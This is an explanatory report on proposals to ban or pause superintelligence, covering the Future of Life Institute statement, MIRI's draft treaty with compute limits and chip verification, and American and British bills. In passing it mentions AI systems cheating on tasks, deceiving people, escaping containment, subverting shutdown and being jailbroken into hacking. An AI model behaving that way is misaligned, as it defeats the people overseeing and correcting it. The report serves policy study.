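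Counting supporters and dissenters would not settle how safe a system is. Suppose that 90 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the other ten put it at 20%. Many people would call this a broad consensus that the risk is very low, yet the average estimate is about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the dissenters. Waiting for the ten wastes time if they are mistaken, but outvoting them could be fatal if they have noticed something that the others missed. A good procedure would therefore involve finding out why the experts disagree and what evidence would resolve the disagreement.

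Biologists once agreed among themselves when a restriction on research should end. In 1974 Paul Berg and other scientists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because a modified microbe might spread disease. Researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Despite some dissent, they agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded.

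Asilomar shows that scientists can end a conditional halt without being unanimous or declaring the whole technology safe. But the biologists had advantages that AI researchers lack. They could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, whereas a superintelligent AI might look for ways to escape its containment. A major funder could also withhold grants from scientists who broke the guidelines, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI. Asilomar also isn't a model for meeting the second exit condition, public buy-in, because the scientists reached their agreement largely without the public.

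### Whose consent would count

The statement doesn't define "strong" buy-in or say which public must give it. A simple majority of American voters might be enough, or the condition might require large majorities in every country exposed to the risk. Support also depends on how the question is worded. In the AI Policy Institute's results, support for a ban was 42 points higher when the alternative was no regulation than when it was mandatory standards. A government that wanted to lift or keep the ban could look for wording that produced the answer it wanted.

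People would also need to know what they were consenting to. In an undated poll by Public First, the firm that Politico used, 44% of Americans said they hadn't known that leading AI laboratories were trying to build superintelligence. Only 23% thought it was a good idea to try.

The second condition matters most to people outside the countries that lead in AI. One signatory argued in a forum essay that everyone would share the risks of superintelligence while the United States or China, or both, kept the benefits. The leading countries could then prevent others from building their own, much as the first nuclear powers limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and the rest of humanity would live in a "perpetual technological cage". The argument assumes that the technical means work and that the developers stay in control, so a scientific consensus on safety would not answer it. Only a consent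 requirement could answer it, and only if it included the people who would be prevented from building their own superintelligence.

Polling offers some evidence of caution outside the United States. Politico's pollster asked people in six countries the same question, and support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. All six are wealthy Western countries, so the poll leaves out most of the world's population.

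### Whether the ban could ever end

Ball argued that researchers can establish whether a superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of one and studying it in a constrained setting, not by speculating about it. If he is right, a ban on building one would prevent the research needed to lift the ban.

Supporters can reply that much safety research could continue during the ban, because the statement leaves weaker models alone. But researchers can't learn from weaker models how one able to defeat its overseers would behave. At some point the experts would have to either accept an extrapolation from weaker models or let someone build a stronger one.

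Ball feared that if governments allowed one approved group to do that, they would create a monopoly, perhaps a global cartel of governments, over the world's most powerful technology. Tegmark instead imagines companies competing to meet the safety standard, as drug companies do, because the first to succeed would make a lot of money. Drug companies can start trials safely, with a few volunteers and small doses. The closest equivalent for AI would be to approve small increases in capability one at a time, which would work only if the warning signs appeared before the dangerous step.

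The experts' incentives could also prolong the ban, because they would be blamed for approving a system that caused a disaster, while patients who died because they rejected a system that would have cured a disease would never know. Regulators could reduce this bias by publishing in advance what evidence they would accept and reviewing the ban at fixed dates, but the statement includes neither provision. It also gives only minimum conditions for lifting the ban, so meeting both would not oblige anyone to lift it.

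Still, the ban's supporters want it to last as long as the danger does. Ball himself wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had opposed superintelligence forever, and that "until proven safe" was the part that worried him. Some politicians have since proposed a permanent ban. A September 2026 proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would prohibit superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

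### Proof, benefits and definitions

Ball also objected that regulators don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation authorities, for example, check that an aircraft's parts and the companies that make them meet particular standards, but don't require proof that the aircraft will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write comparable standards for a system as general as a superintelligence.

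Tegmark replied that the law can require a measured risk instead of proof. He cited nuclear power, where, as he described the rule, a company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before building a reactor. This answers the charge that the condition is impossible in principle, but it also shows how far AI is from meeting it. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has failure rates for superintelligences. The acceptable level of risk may also differ. A hundred reactors at the nuclear limit would have an expected half a meltdown in 50 years. Society tolerates that risk because it can survive a meltdown, but the same risk could be far too high for a system that might kill everyone.

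A critic in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* called the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. Ball thought preventive regulation would deprive humanity of many wonderful possibilities. Tegmark answered that most of the benefits don't require superintelligence. He cited AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes and helps drug researchers, and self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save more than a million lives a year. He would rather have a safe superintelligence in 20 years than an unsafe one in three.

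Whether that delay is worth it depends on how much superintelligence could add to such tools. Suppose it would save ten million more lives a year than they could. Waiting 17 years would then mean 170 million more deaths, about 2% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about two percentage points. On these numbers, someone who thinks the risk is below 1% would reject the ban. Amodei estimates a one-in-four chance that things go very badly. If that is taken to mean extinction, the ban would be worth it even if waiting removed only a tenth of the risk.

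The remaining objection is that the term "superintelligence" is too vague for an enforceable ban. Ball predicted that by about 2030 an AI system might have largely solved mathematics and be better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, without posing the dangers that Tegmark fears. A legal definition of superintelligence could ban that system by accident. Supporters note that people campaigned against child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a one-sentence appeal, but a law would eventually need definitions, as child labour laws did.

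Tegmark's own solution is to leave superintelligence out of the law. If credible experts think a system could cause serious harm, its developer would have to show, for example, that it won't escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. Ball pointed out that this is a licensing system for frontier AI, no longer a ban on superintelligence. He expected other interests to use such a system to block AI that threatened their jobs or profits.

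Licensing would also change which systems are exempt. Tegmark wants controllable tools to stay under ordinary liability law, in which courts award damages after harm occurs. But under his test, a model far short of superintelligence would need approval if it could do enough damage. GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious candidate because it can break into well-defended computer systems. Regulators could avoid defining superintelligence but would still have to decide which weaker systems were dangerous enough to need approval.

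## The MIRI treaty draft and its limits on training compute

A few weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its statement, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement between governments to show what a ban could look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with numerical limits on AI training. The researchers offer the draft as an example for governments to negotiate from. They say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and they acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

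The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so a second clause matters more in practice. Under it, governments would assume that any unauthorised training above the draft's compute limits is aimed at superintelligence. An inspector would only have to show that a training run exceeded a limit, whatever the resulting model could do.

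### The case for halting first

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders implied that safety couldn't wait until after superintelligence. They didn't explain why, but Scher and colleagues do. Training sets a model's parameters automatically, so nobody can write a goal into them by hand or be certain how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers still haven't solved easier problems, such as preventing jailbreaks and stopping models from cheating on tasks. People can correct such failures only while AI systems are too weak to take over, so researchers would get one chance to learn whether their methods work on stronger ones.

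The draft calls for the halt to begin well before that point, partly because nobody knows where it lies. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the sensible thing is to brake. A late halt would also need harsher rules. As long as no existing model is dangerous to run, governments can restrict the training of new models and leave people free to use the old ones. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would have to police its use as well.

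That last argument may already be out of date. In August 2025 the authors judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. By autumn 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 could run alignment experiments for two days at a time, and GPT-6 Astra could break into well-defended software. An agreement that started now and left every existing model free would leave these two free as well, so it would probably need stricter controls on use than the draft provides.

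The MIRI treaty draft treats even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could accept the rest of the argument and still think a halt that might last decades would sacrifice too much.

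### Control by two governments

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Every decision would need the consent of both. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because only members could own large clusters of AI chips.

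An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spread power more widely. It gave the council 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and let them decide most matters by majority. The later version better fits the distribution of power in AI and needs fewer governments to agree on a change, but it gives each of two rivals a veto over almost everything.

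The agreement would have no end date, and its articles contain no exit condition. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest what governments might require before lifting the limits:

- a strong field of alignment research with a record, over several years, of solving the problems it takes on
- an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
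- a single development project, monitored globally, that proceeds with caution

They expect that meeting such conditions could take decades. Governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's statement, the draft specifies who would decide. The council could relax the limits whenever both members agreed, so either member could keep the ban in place by refusing. The list of conditions does not include public consent, the statement's second condition.

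The halt could also end badly before anyone meets the conditions. Scher and colleagues write, in the version they presented at a 2026 conference, that leaders might suspect a covert project and have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the agreement so they can build a superintelligence themselves.

### The limits and what stays free

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
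| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, in a monitored facility |

For a training run in the monitored range, the developer would have to give the technical body its training code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could later pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The draft's commentary describes these runs as needing a report but no approval, which contradicts the article. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, follows the article.

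Post-training normally means any training after the long first phase. The draft also applies the term to all further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Governments couldn't stop people from using the downloaded copies, but the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to prevent large improvements to them.

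People could therefore keep using every model they already had, including those far above the new limits, and could adapt them with modest further training. The rules would not cover household computers. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so matching a 16-chip cluster would take roughly 50 to 160 PCs. The technical body could also make exceptions for specialised work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP.

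The six imaginary models from the discussion of thresholds show how the tiers would work. The ban at 10^24 FLOP would stop both dangerous general models and two of the three harmless ones. The remaining harmless model and the dangerous biology model, at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, would need approval. Inspectors might then catch the biology model, which a single threshold at 10^24 FLOP would miss. However, the draft allows a presumption of approval for medical technology, and a model for designing drugs might qualify.

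### What 16 chips can do

The limit on unregistered clusters has to fit the limits on training, because a small cluster can do as much calculation as a large one if its owner waits long enough:

training time = FLOP limit / (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% efficiency, 16 of them do 6.4 × 10^15 useful FLOP per second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.

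| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with 8-bit numbers and 50% efficiency. Under these assumptions, 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

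Under either set of assumptions, the cluster limit is a serious obstacle only to runs near 10^24 FLOP. The owner of 16 unregistered chips could pass the monitoring threshold in one to three weeks and the post-training limit in about ten weeks to six months. Both would be illegal without approval, but no inspector would be watching the chips. The authors accept that people could reach the lower limit this way, because they expect small-scale training to pose little risk. A run to 10^24 FLOP would take unusually long, which might give others time to detect it.

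A higher cluster limit would weaken the ban considerably, because a developer with 100 unregistered chips could secretly reach 10^24 FLOP in under a year. A lower limit would slow cheats down but be harder to enforce. In his August 2025 talk, Scher set the limit at eight chips. The published draft raised it to 16, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that even clusters of that size probably can't be monitored reliably. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower, so they are hard to detect from a building's electricity use.

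Owners could also pool their chips. Ten linked clusters of 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months if they worked as efficiently as one large cluster. The draft therefore counts chips networked to do a job together as a single cluster, even if they are in different buildings.

### Why the limits are so low

The ban's compute threshold would be a tenth of the European Union's and a hundredth of the main American ones. This is slightly below the compute used to train some open-weight models that were near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). MIRI estimates that a training run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars.

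The MIRI treaty draft doesn't claim that models of this size are dangerous. It treats direct limits on capabilities as preferable, but developers can measure capabilities only after training, when it might be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Scaling laws estimate how well a larger model will predict text, which is hard to translate into abilities such as automating research. They also assume fixed training methods and data, both of which are improving quickly.

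MIRI imagined a delay of one or two years before an agreement took effect. Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP by then would be more capable than one trained with the same compute when MIRI chose that number. MIRI also thought that frontier models might be close to some dangerous abilities, so it wanted new models to stay below the frontier.

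MIRI describes its limit of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this isn't enough compute to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. The gamble seems fairly safe, since no model trained with far more compute is a superintelligence. This also suggests that the limit could be higher. Raising it to 10^25 FLOP would permit ten times as much training compute, and people have widely used models of that size without a catastrophe. But it would also leave a smaller safety margin if training methods improve or someone cheats.

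The treaty's drafters fear that missing a dangerous model could kill everyone, and they cannot reliably estimate how likely any given model is to be dangerous. Together, these favour a very low limit on training compute under the formula for setting a threshold.

### Why research is restricted too

A cap on compute wouldn't stop AI progress if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same amount. Scher and colleagues worry about steady improvement, a sudden advance that gives little warning, and new kinds of AI that need far fewer chips than today's. Any of these could make an unregistered cluster powerful enough to be a concern.

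The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers training methods that spread the work across distant computers, forms of AI other than machine learning, and the design or manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into research it monitors and research that members must ban. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

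Under the agreement, alignment work would be hard to classify as safety research or forbidden progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was meant to make models follow people's intentions, but it also made them much more useful. A similar discovery might be classified either way, depending on who judged it. Scher and colleagues leave such decisions to a research division in the technical body.

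### How members would check on each other

Each member would have 120 days to find, register and start monitoring its large clusters. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as customers already use rented chips. Authorities would start with compulsory reports and compare these with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. The authors think that data centres with 10,000 H100s or more are fairly easy to find. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be hard to find.

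New chips are easier to track because a few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes a machine essential to that process. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a registered facility.

They would then have to check how the chips are used. One method is to allow only slow connections between groups of chips. This would make large training runs impractical, because the groups must constantly exchange updates to the model. Ordinary use could continue, because groups that only answer users' questions need to exchange very little. Inspectors could also repeat small parts of a declared job and check whether the results match.

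Research on these methods is at an early stage, and the first would become less effective if training across slow connections improved. If the technical body couldn't verify how a facility was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off until it could.

### Two other treaty designs

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had already proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute. It has separate danger and moratorium thresholds, which makes sense because governments may choose to stop development at a different level from the one they consider dangerous. MIRI's draft instead builds the safety margin into a single threshold, set well below any level MIRI considers dangerous.

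A 2025 review of international agreements on AI safety proposes a conditional treaty, under which projects above a compute threshold would be audited and could continue if they passed. This would allow harmless large models that MIRI's ban would stop. But auditors would need to recognise a dangerous system, and nobody knows how to do that for a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reject licensing as a solution for the same reason, arguing that regulators don't know how to align advanced AI any better than companies do.

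The choice between a ban and a conditional treaty depends on how much one trusts the audits. If audits can reliably stop a dangerous project in time, the conditional treaty achieves the same safety while giving up less. Otherwise, it gives official approval to the projects that MIRI wants to prevent. A treaty could also combine the two, requiring audits for models up to the level where auditors have experience and banning models beyond it, but someone would still have to decide where that experience ends.

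### The burden on ordinary developers

The limits are low enough to affect many people who have no plans to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, that very few individuals own that many, and that no hobbyist would reach 10^22 FLOP by accident. Since existing models would stay available, most people who use AI or build products on it could continue to do so.

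This is a good answer for hobbyists but a weaker one for universities and small companies. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and renting chips is much cheaper than buying them. With the assumptions Clark used for larger runs, 10^22 FLOP takes about 3,500 chip-hours, which cost around $11,000 at the median reserved price of November 2026. A university group anywhere in the world that spent $15,000 on a training run would need written permission from inspectors of two governments.

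Delay could harm such a group as much as refusal could. In the earlier treaty draft, a developer could go ahead if the agency hadn't replied within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. The newer draft has no such rule, so silence from either government would block the run.

In the conference version, Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks they accept, including lost benefits from more capable AI and losses for industry and financial markets. They argue that racing towards superintelligence would be worse. Anyone who agrees with them about the danger can accept these drawbacks, even though they aren't small.

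### The intrusion into research

The restrictions on research would reach further into people's lives than the limits on chips. Members could interview researchers, track where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. If the monitoring also covered everyone who attends the main AI conferences, it would involve about 70,000 people.

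Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but point out that governments already do it. For example, a 1946 American law makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private researcher discovers it. American courts have never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech, so similar restrictions might not survive a legal challenge.

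The MIRI treaty draft answers the charge that these powers invite authoritarian abuse by arguing that the present course carries a greater risk. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This comparison is strongest for readers who expect superintelligence soon. It is weaker for those who think superintelligence is many decades away, because the new powers would begin at once, long before the danger they guard against.

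The restrictions might not work, and Scher called checks on banned research one of the plan's weak points. A large secret project would need many people and chips, but a few researchers looking for a new kind of AI might need only ordinary computers. Whistleblowers could help, and the draft would offer them protection and asylum, but a team of three is less likely to have one than a company of a thousand.

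### Cheating

A government could sign the agreement and hide a cluster. The authors estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A thousand of those chips could break the ban in a month and reach 10^25 FLOP in about nine and a half months. The authors aren't sure anyone could find a cluster of that size.

That is roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so a hidden project that exceeded the limit tenfold would still use far less compute than the best models, though better methods would close part of the gap. This is the strongest practical argument for a low limit. To reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time, the project would have to hide 10,000 chips, and the authors think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre that large.

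The United States and China would each use their own intelligence agencies to watch the other. Any member could also request a challenge inspection, which would give a team access to a suspected site within 24 hours. The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The earlier draft's 15-member council would have needed only a majority. A veto would arouse suspicion, but it would give a country that was cheating more time.

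If members had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, they could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its facilities. The draft asks other members not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that clear rules would make such a conflict less likely, because governments would have other ways to settle disputes and would know the consequences of cheating. That is plausible for a small country, but a strike on a data centre in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. Each government would know that the other was reluctant to risk that.

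### Competition with China

The most common objection to a halt is that a rival would carry on. Scher and colleagues largely agree that one would. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that the halt must be global, though a critic could use the same figures to argue that a halt is hopeless.

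The authors concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign, but they expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger. Scher argues that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owners too. A government that believes this has no reason to be the first to build one, even if its rival cheats.

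A government that thinks it could control a superintelligence would have a reason to keep racing, since winning could bring it lasting dominance. Verification can't persuade such a government to stop, though it can reassure two governments that both want to. The agreement's prospects therefore depend mainly on whether leaders in both countries come to share the draft's view of alignment, and much less on how well inspectors can count chips.

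The United States and China could also each see the terms as unfair. The paper lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its plan. China might object that the country with the best existing models could keep using them, while everyone else lost the right to train anything comparable.

Earlier arms control offers some encouragement. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they agreed to limit their missiles and let inspectors verify the reductions. But the United States left one of those treaties in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. AI also has far more money behind it than some technologies that governments have restricted. Scher compares the market for ozone-damaging chemicals, worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out, with Nvidia's stock market value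 of $4 trillion. The comparison is rough because one figure is for a yearly market and the other is a company's value.

MIRI doesn't expect the two countries to adopt the whole agreement at once. Its *Summary* describes a path that begins with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Each country would start tracking its own chips, and officials would set up secure lines of communication and warn each other of large training runs. The two governments would then negotiate limits on training while testing verification methods together, and turn the results into a binding agreement. Most of these early steps would be useful even without a final agreement, because they would reduce the chance that one government mistakes the other's AI project for preparation for an attack. But they would not stop anyone from training a more capable model in the meantime.

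## The American and British bills to ban superintelligence

MIRI's draft agreement depends on both the United States and China accepting it. In September 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London proposed starting with national bans and having their governments pursue an international one. Both bills define superintelligence by what a system can do, not by its training compute. Because those abilities are hard to measure before it is too late, both bills also restrict precursors, which are abilities, activities or resources that could lead to superintelligence.

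### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. They introduced it on 23 September, according to their press release that day (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). The Senate version is S. 5493. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives 3 September as the date of introduction, but the sponsors still called the bill "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

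The sponsors' description of superintelligence changed during those three weeks. The earlier version comes from a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the later one from the press release. In both, a system counts as superintelligence if it fits either the comparison with people or the description of danger.

| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
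| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds human performance across most domains |
| Systems that fall short but are easy to modify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Danger | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

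The change matters because the first description included systems that only match people, so it would have banned artificial general intelligence too. Under the second, a system must be better than people to qualify.

This bill would ban superintelligence permanently, even if a developer could prove that its system was safe. The 2025 statement, by contrast, would lift its ban once scientists agreed on safety and the public consented. Under the bill, a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built.

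The bill's pause on advanced AI, by contrast, would end once the new department was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then submit plans before developing an advanced system and need the department's final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These conditions are administrative, so the department could meet them by writing weak rules, without any progress in alignment. Congress could also prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, even if researchers had solved alignment.

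A separate rule in the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six listed precursor characteristics. Deployment includes use inside a company. Del Schlangen's analysis of the bill, published in November by the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's definition of a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence.

The first characteristic on the list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The list also covers bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. In their September announcement, the sponsors said they would also ban, for example, the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

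If the precursor rule continued after the pause, the end of the pause would help only developers whose models had none of these characteristics. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could make a banned model legal by changing it. But training a model to refuse does not remove an ability. GPT-6 Astra refused most jailbroken requests for forbidden cyber help but could still carry out the attacks.

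Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a court action that would force the company to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business permanently.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

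ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition in the bill that Sobel presented, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, is almost identical.

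This definition doesn't mention human performance or breadth of ability. It would leave alone the harmless expert in mathematics, coding and law that Dean Ball imagined, while the American comparison with people might ban that system. On the other hand, a program that could do nothing except shut down military networks might count as a superintelligence in Britain. The British definition is therefore closer to the danger itself, but an inspector can't safely find out whether a system could defeat an army. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by limiting compute. ControlAI's draft relies on three kinds of precursor:

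- Precursor resources are measurable inputs, and ministers must include compute among them. The government would designate large suppliers, which would have to record who receives their computing power, how much, and for what purpose. The draft sets no maximum.
- Precursor skills are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering the training data.
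- Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. Ministers must include automated AI research, and anyone who intentionally pursued it would commit an offence.

The draft bill's rules on precursor skills go beyond a duty to take precautions. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence, one of the gravest offences in the bill. For example, a London security company might train an AI agent to break into its clients' networks without supervision so that the clients can repair the weaknesses. The company would be trying to improve a precursor skill, and the draft doesn't accept the benefits of the work as a defence.

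If a skill improves by accident, the draft presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. A prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have considered the risk or stopped. The government would also have to create a reporting scheme that lets developers who had taken the right measures disclose an accident without fear of prosecution.

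The maximum sentence for developing or operating a superintelligence, or for automating AI research, would be life imprisonment. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so the £18 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below £180 million. A startup with a turnover of £6 million could be fined three years' turnover, while one of the largest technology companies could be fined about five weeks' turnover. The court would also order the destruction of the model's weights unless investigators needed them.

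Like the American bill, the British one sets no condition for ending its ban. A court deciding whether a developer had been reckless would disregard extra precautions meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent one, so a safety case would not count, however convincing. Under either bill, a developer who found a way to make superintelligence safe would have to persuade the legislature to change the law. This avoids the problem of deciding whose scientific judgement should count, but it gives researchers no standard to work towards.

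### Prospects in Congress and Parliament

Neither bill had much chance of passing in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that lawmakers in the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree on far weaker AI rules. President Trump told the United Nations that whoever won superintelligence would win, and he opposed what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

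Several employees of AI companies supported the American bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Their support does not show how many of their colleagues would accept a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary.

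Casar also acknowledged the objection that the United States shouldn't pause until other countries agree to pause too. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls, but the American pause wouldn't wait for either. If MIRI's researchers are right that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, the pause would gain little time unless an agreement followed quickly.

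*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government refused to back Sobel's bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, partly because they get little time in Parliament. The second reading of Sobel's bill, when MPs first debate its principles, was set for Friday 13 November. If time runs out before MPs reach a bill on such a Friday, a single objection can stop it from advancing that day.

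### Two systems under the definitions

GPT-6 Astra and an ordinary company chatbot show what the definitions would mean in practice. The chatbot might be a small language model that a furniture shop uses to answer questions about deliveries.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| US: exceeds people across most domains | Open to dispute | No |
| US: could destroy or disempower humanity | No public demonstration | No |
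| US: has a precursor characteristic | Yes, hacking | Depends on the meaning of "deceive" |
| UK: could seriously damage security by defeating the authorities | Open to dispute | No |
| UK: training it in Britain would improve a precursor skill | Yes, breaking into computer systems | Very unlikely |

Whether Astra exceeds people depends partly on which people it is compared with. If a model beats the average adult in 80 of 100 domains but the leading specialist in only ten, it exceeds human performance across most domains only by the first standard. The sponsors don't specify either standard in their description or divide human thought into domains. Two prosecutors could therefore get the same test scores for a model and disagree about whether it was a superintelligence.

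Astra is much more clearly a precursor, because it can hack into well-defended systems. The American bill would therefore probably make Astra illegal even if everyone agreed that it was not a superintelligence.

The British definition is open to dispute because a powerful enough attack on police or military computers could damage national security. A prosecutor could cite Astra's cyber abilities, and OpenAI could answer that breaking into one system falls far short of making an army or a government ineffective. No public test resolves this. If Astra is not a superintelligence, British customers could keep using a version trained abroad, because ControlAI's draft covers only activities in the United Kingdom and bans deployment only of superintelligence itself. An American customer would have less protection, since the American precursor rule also covers possession and deployment.

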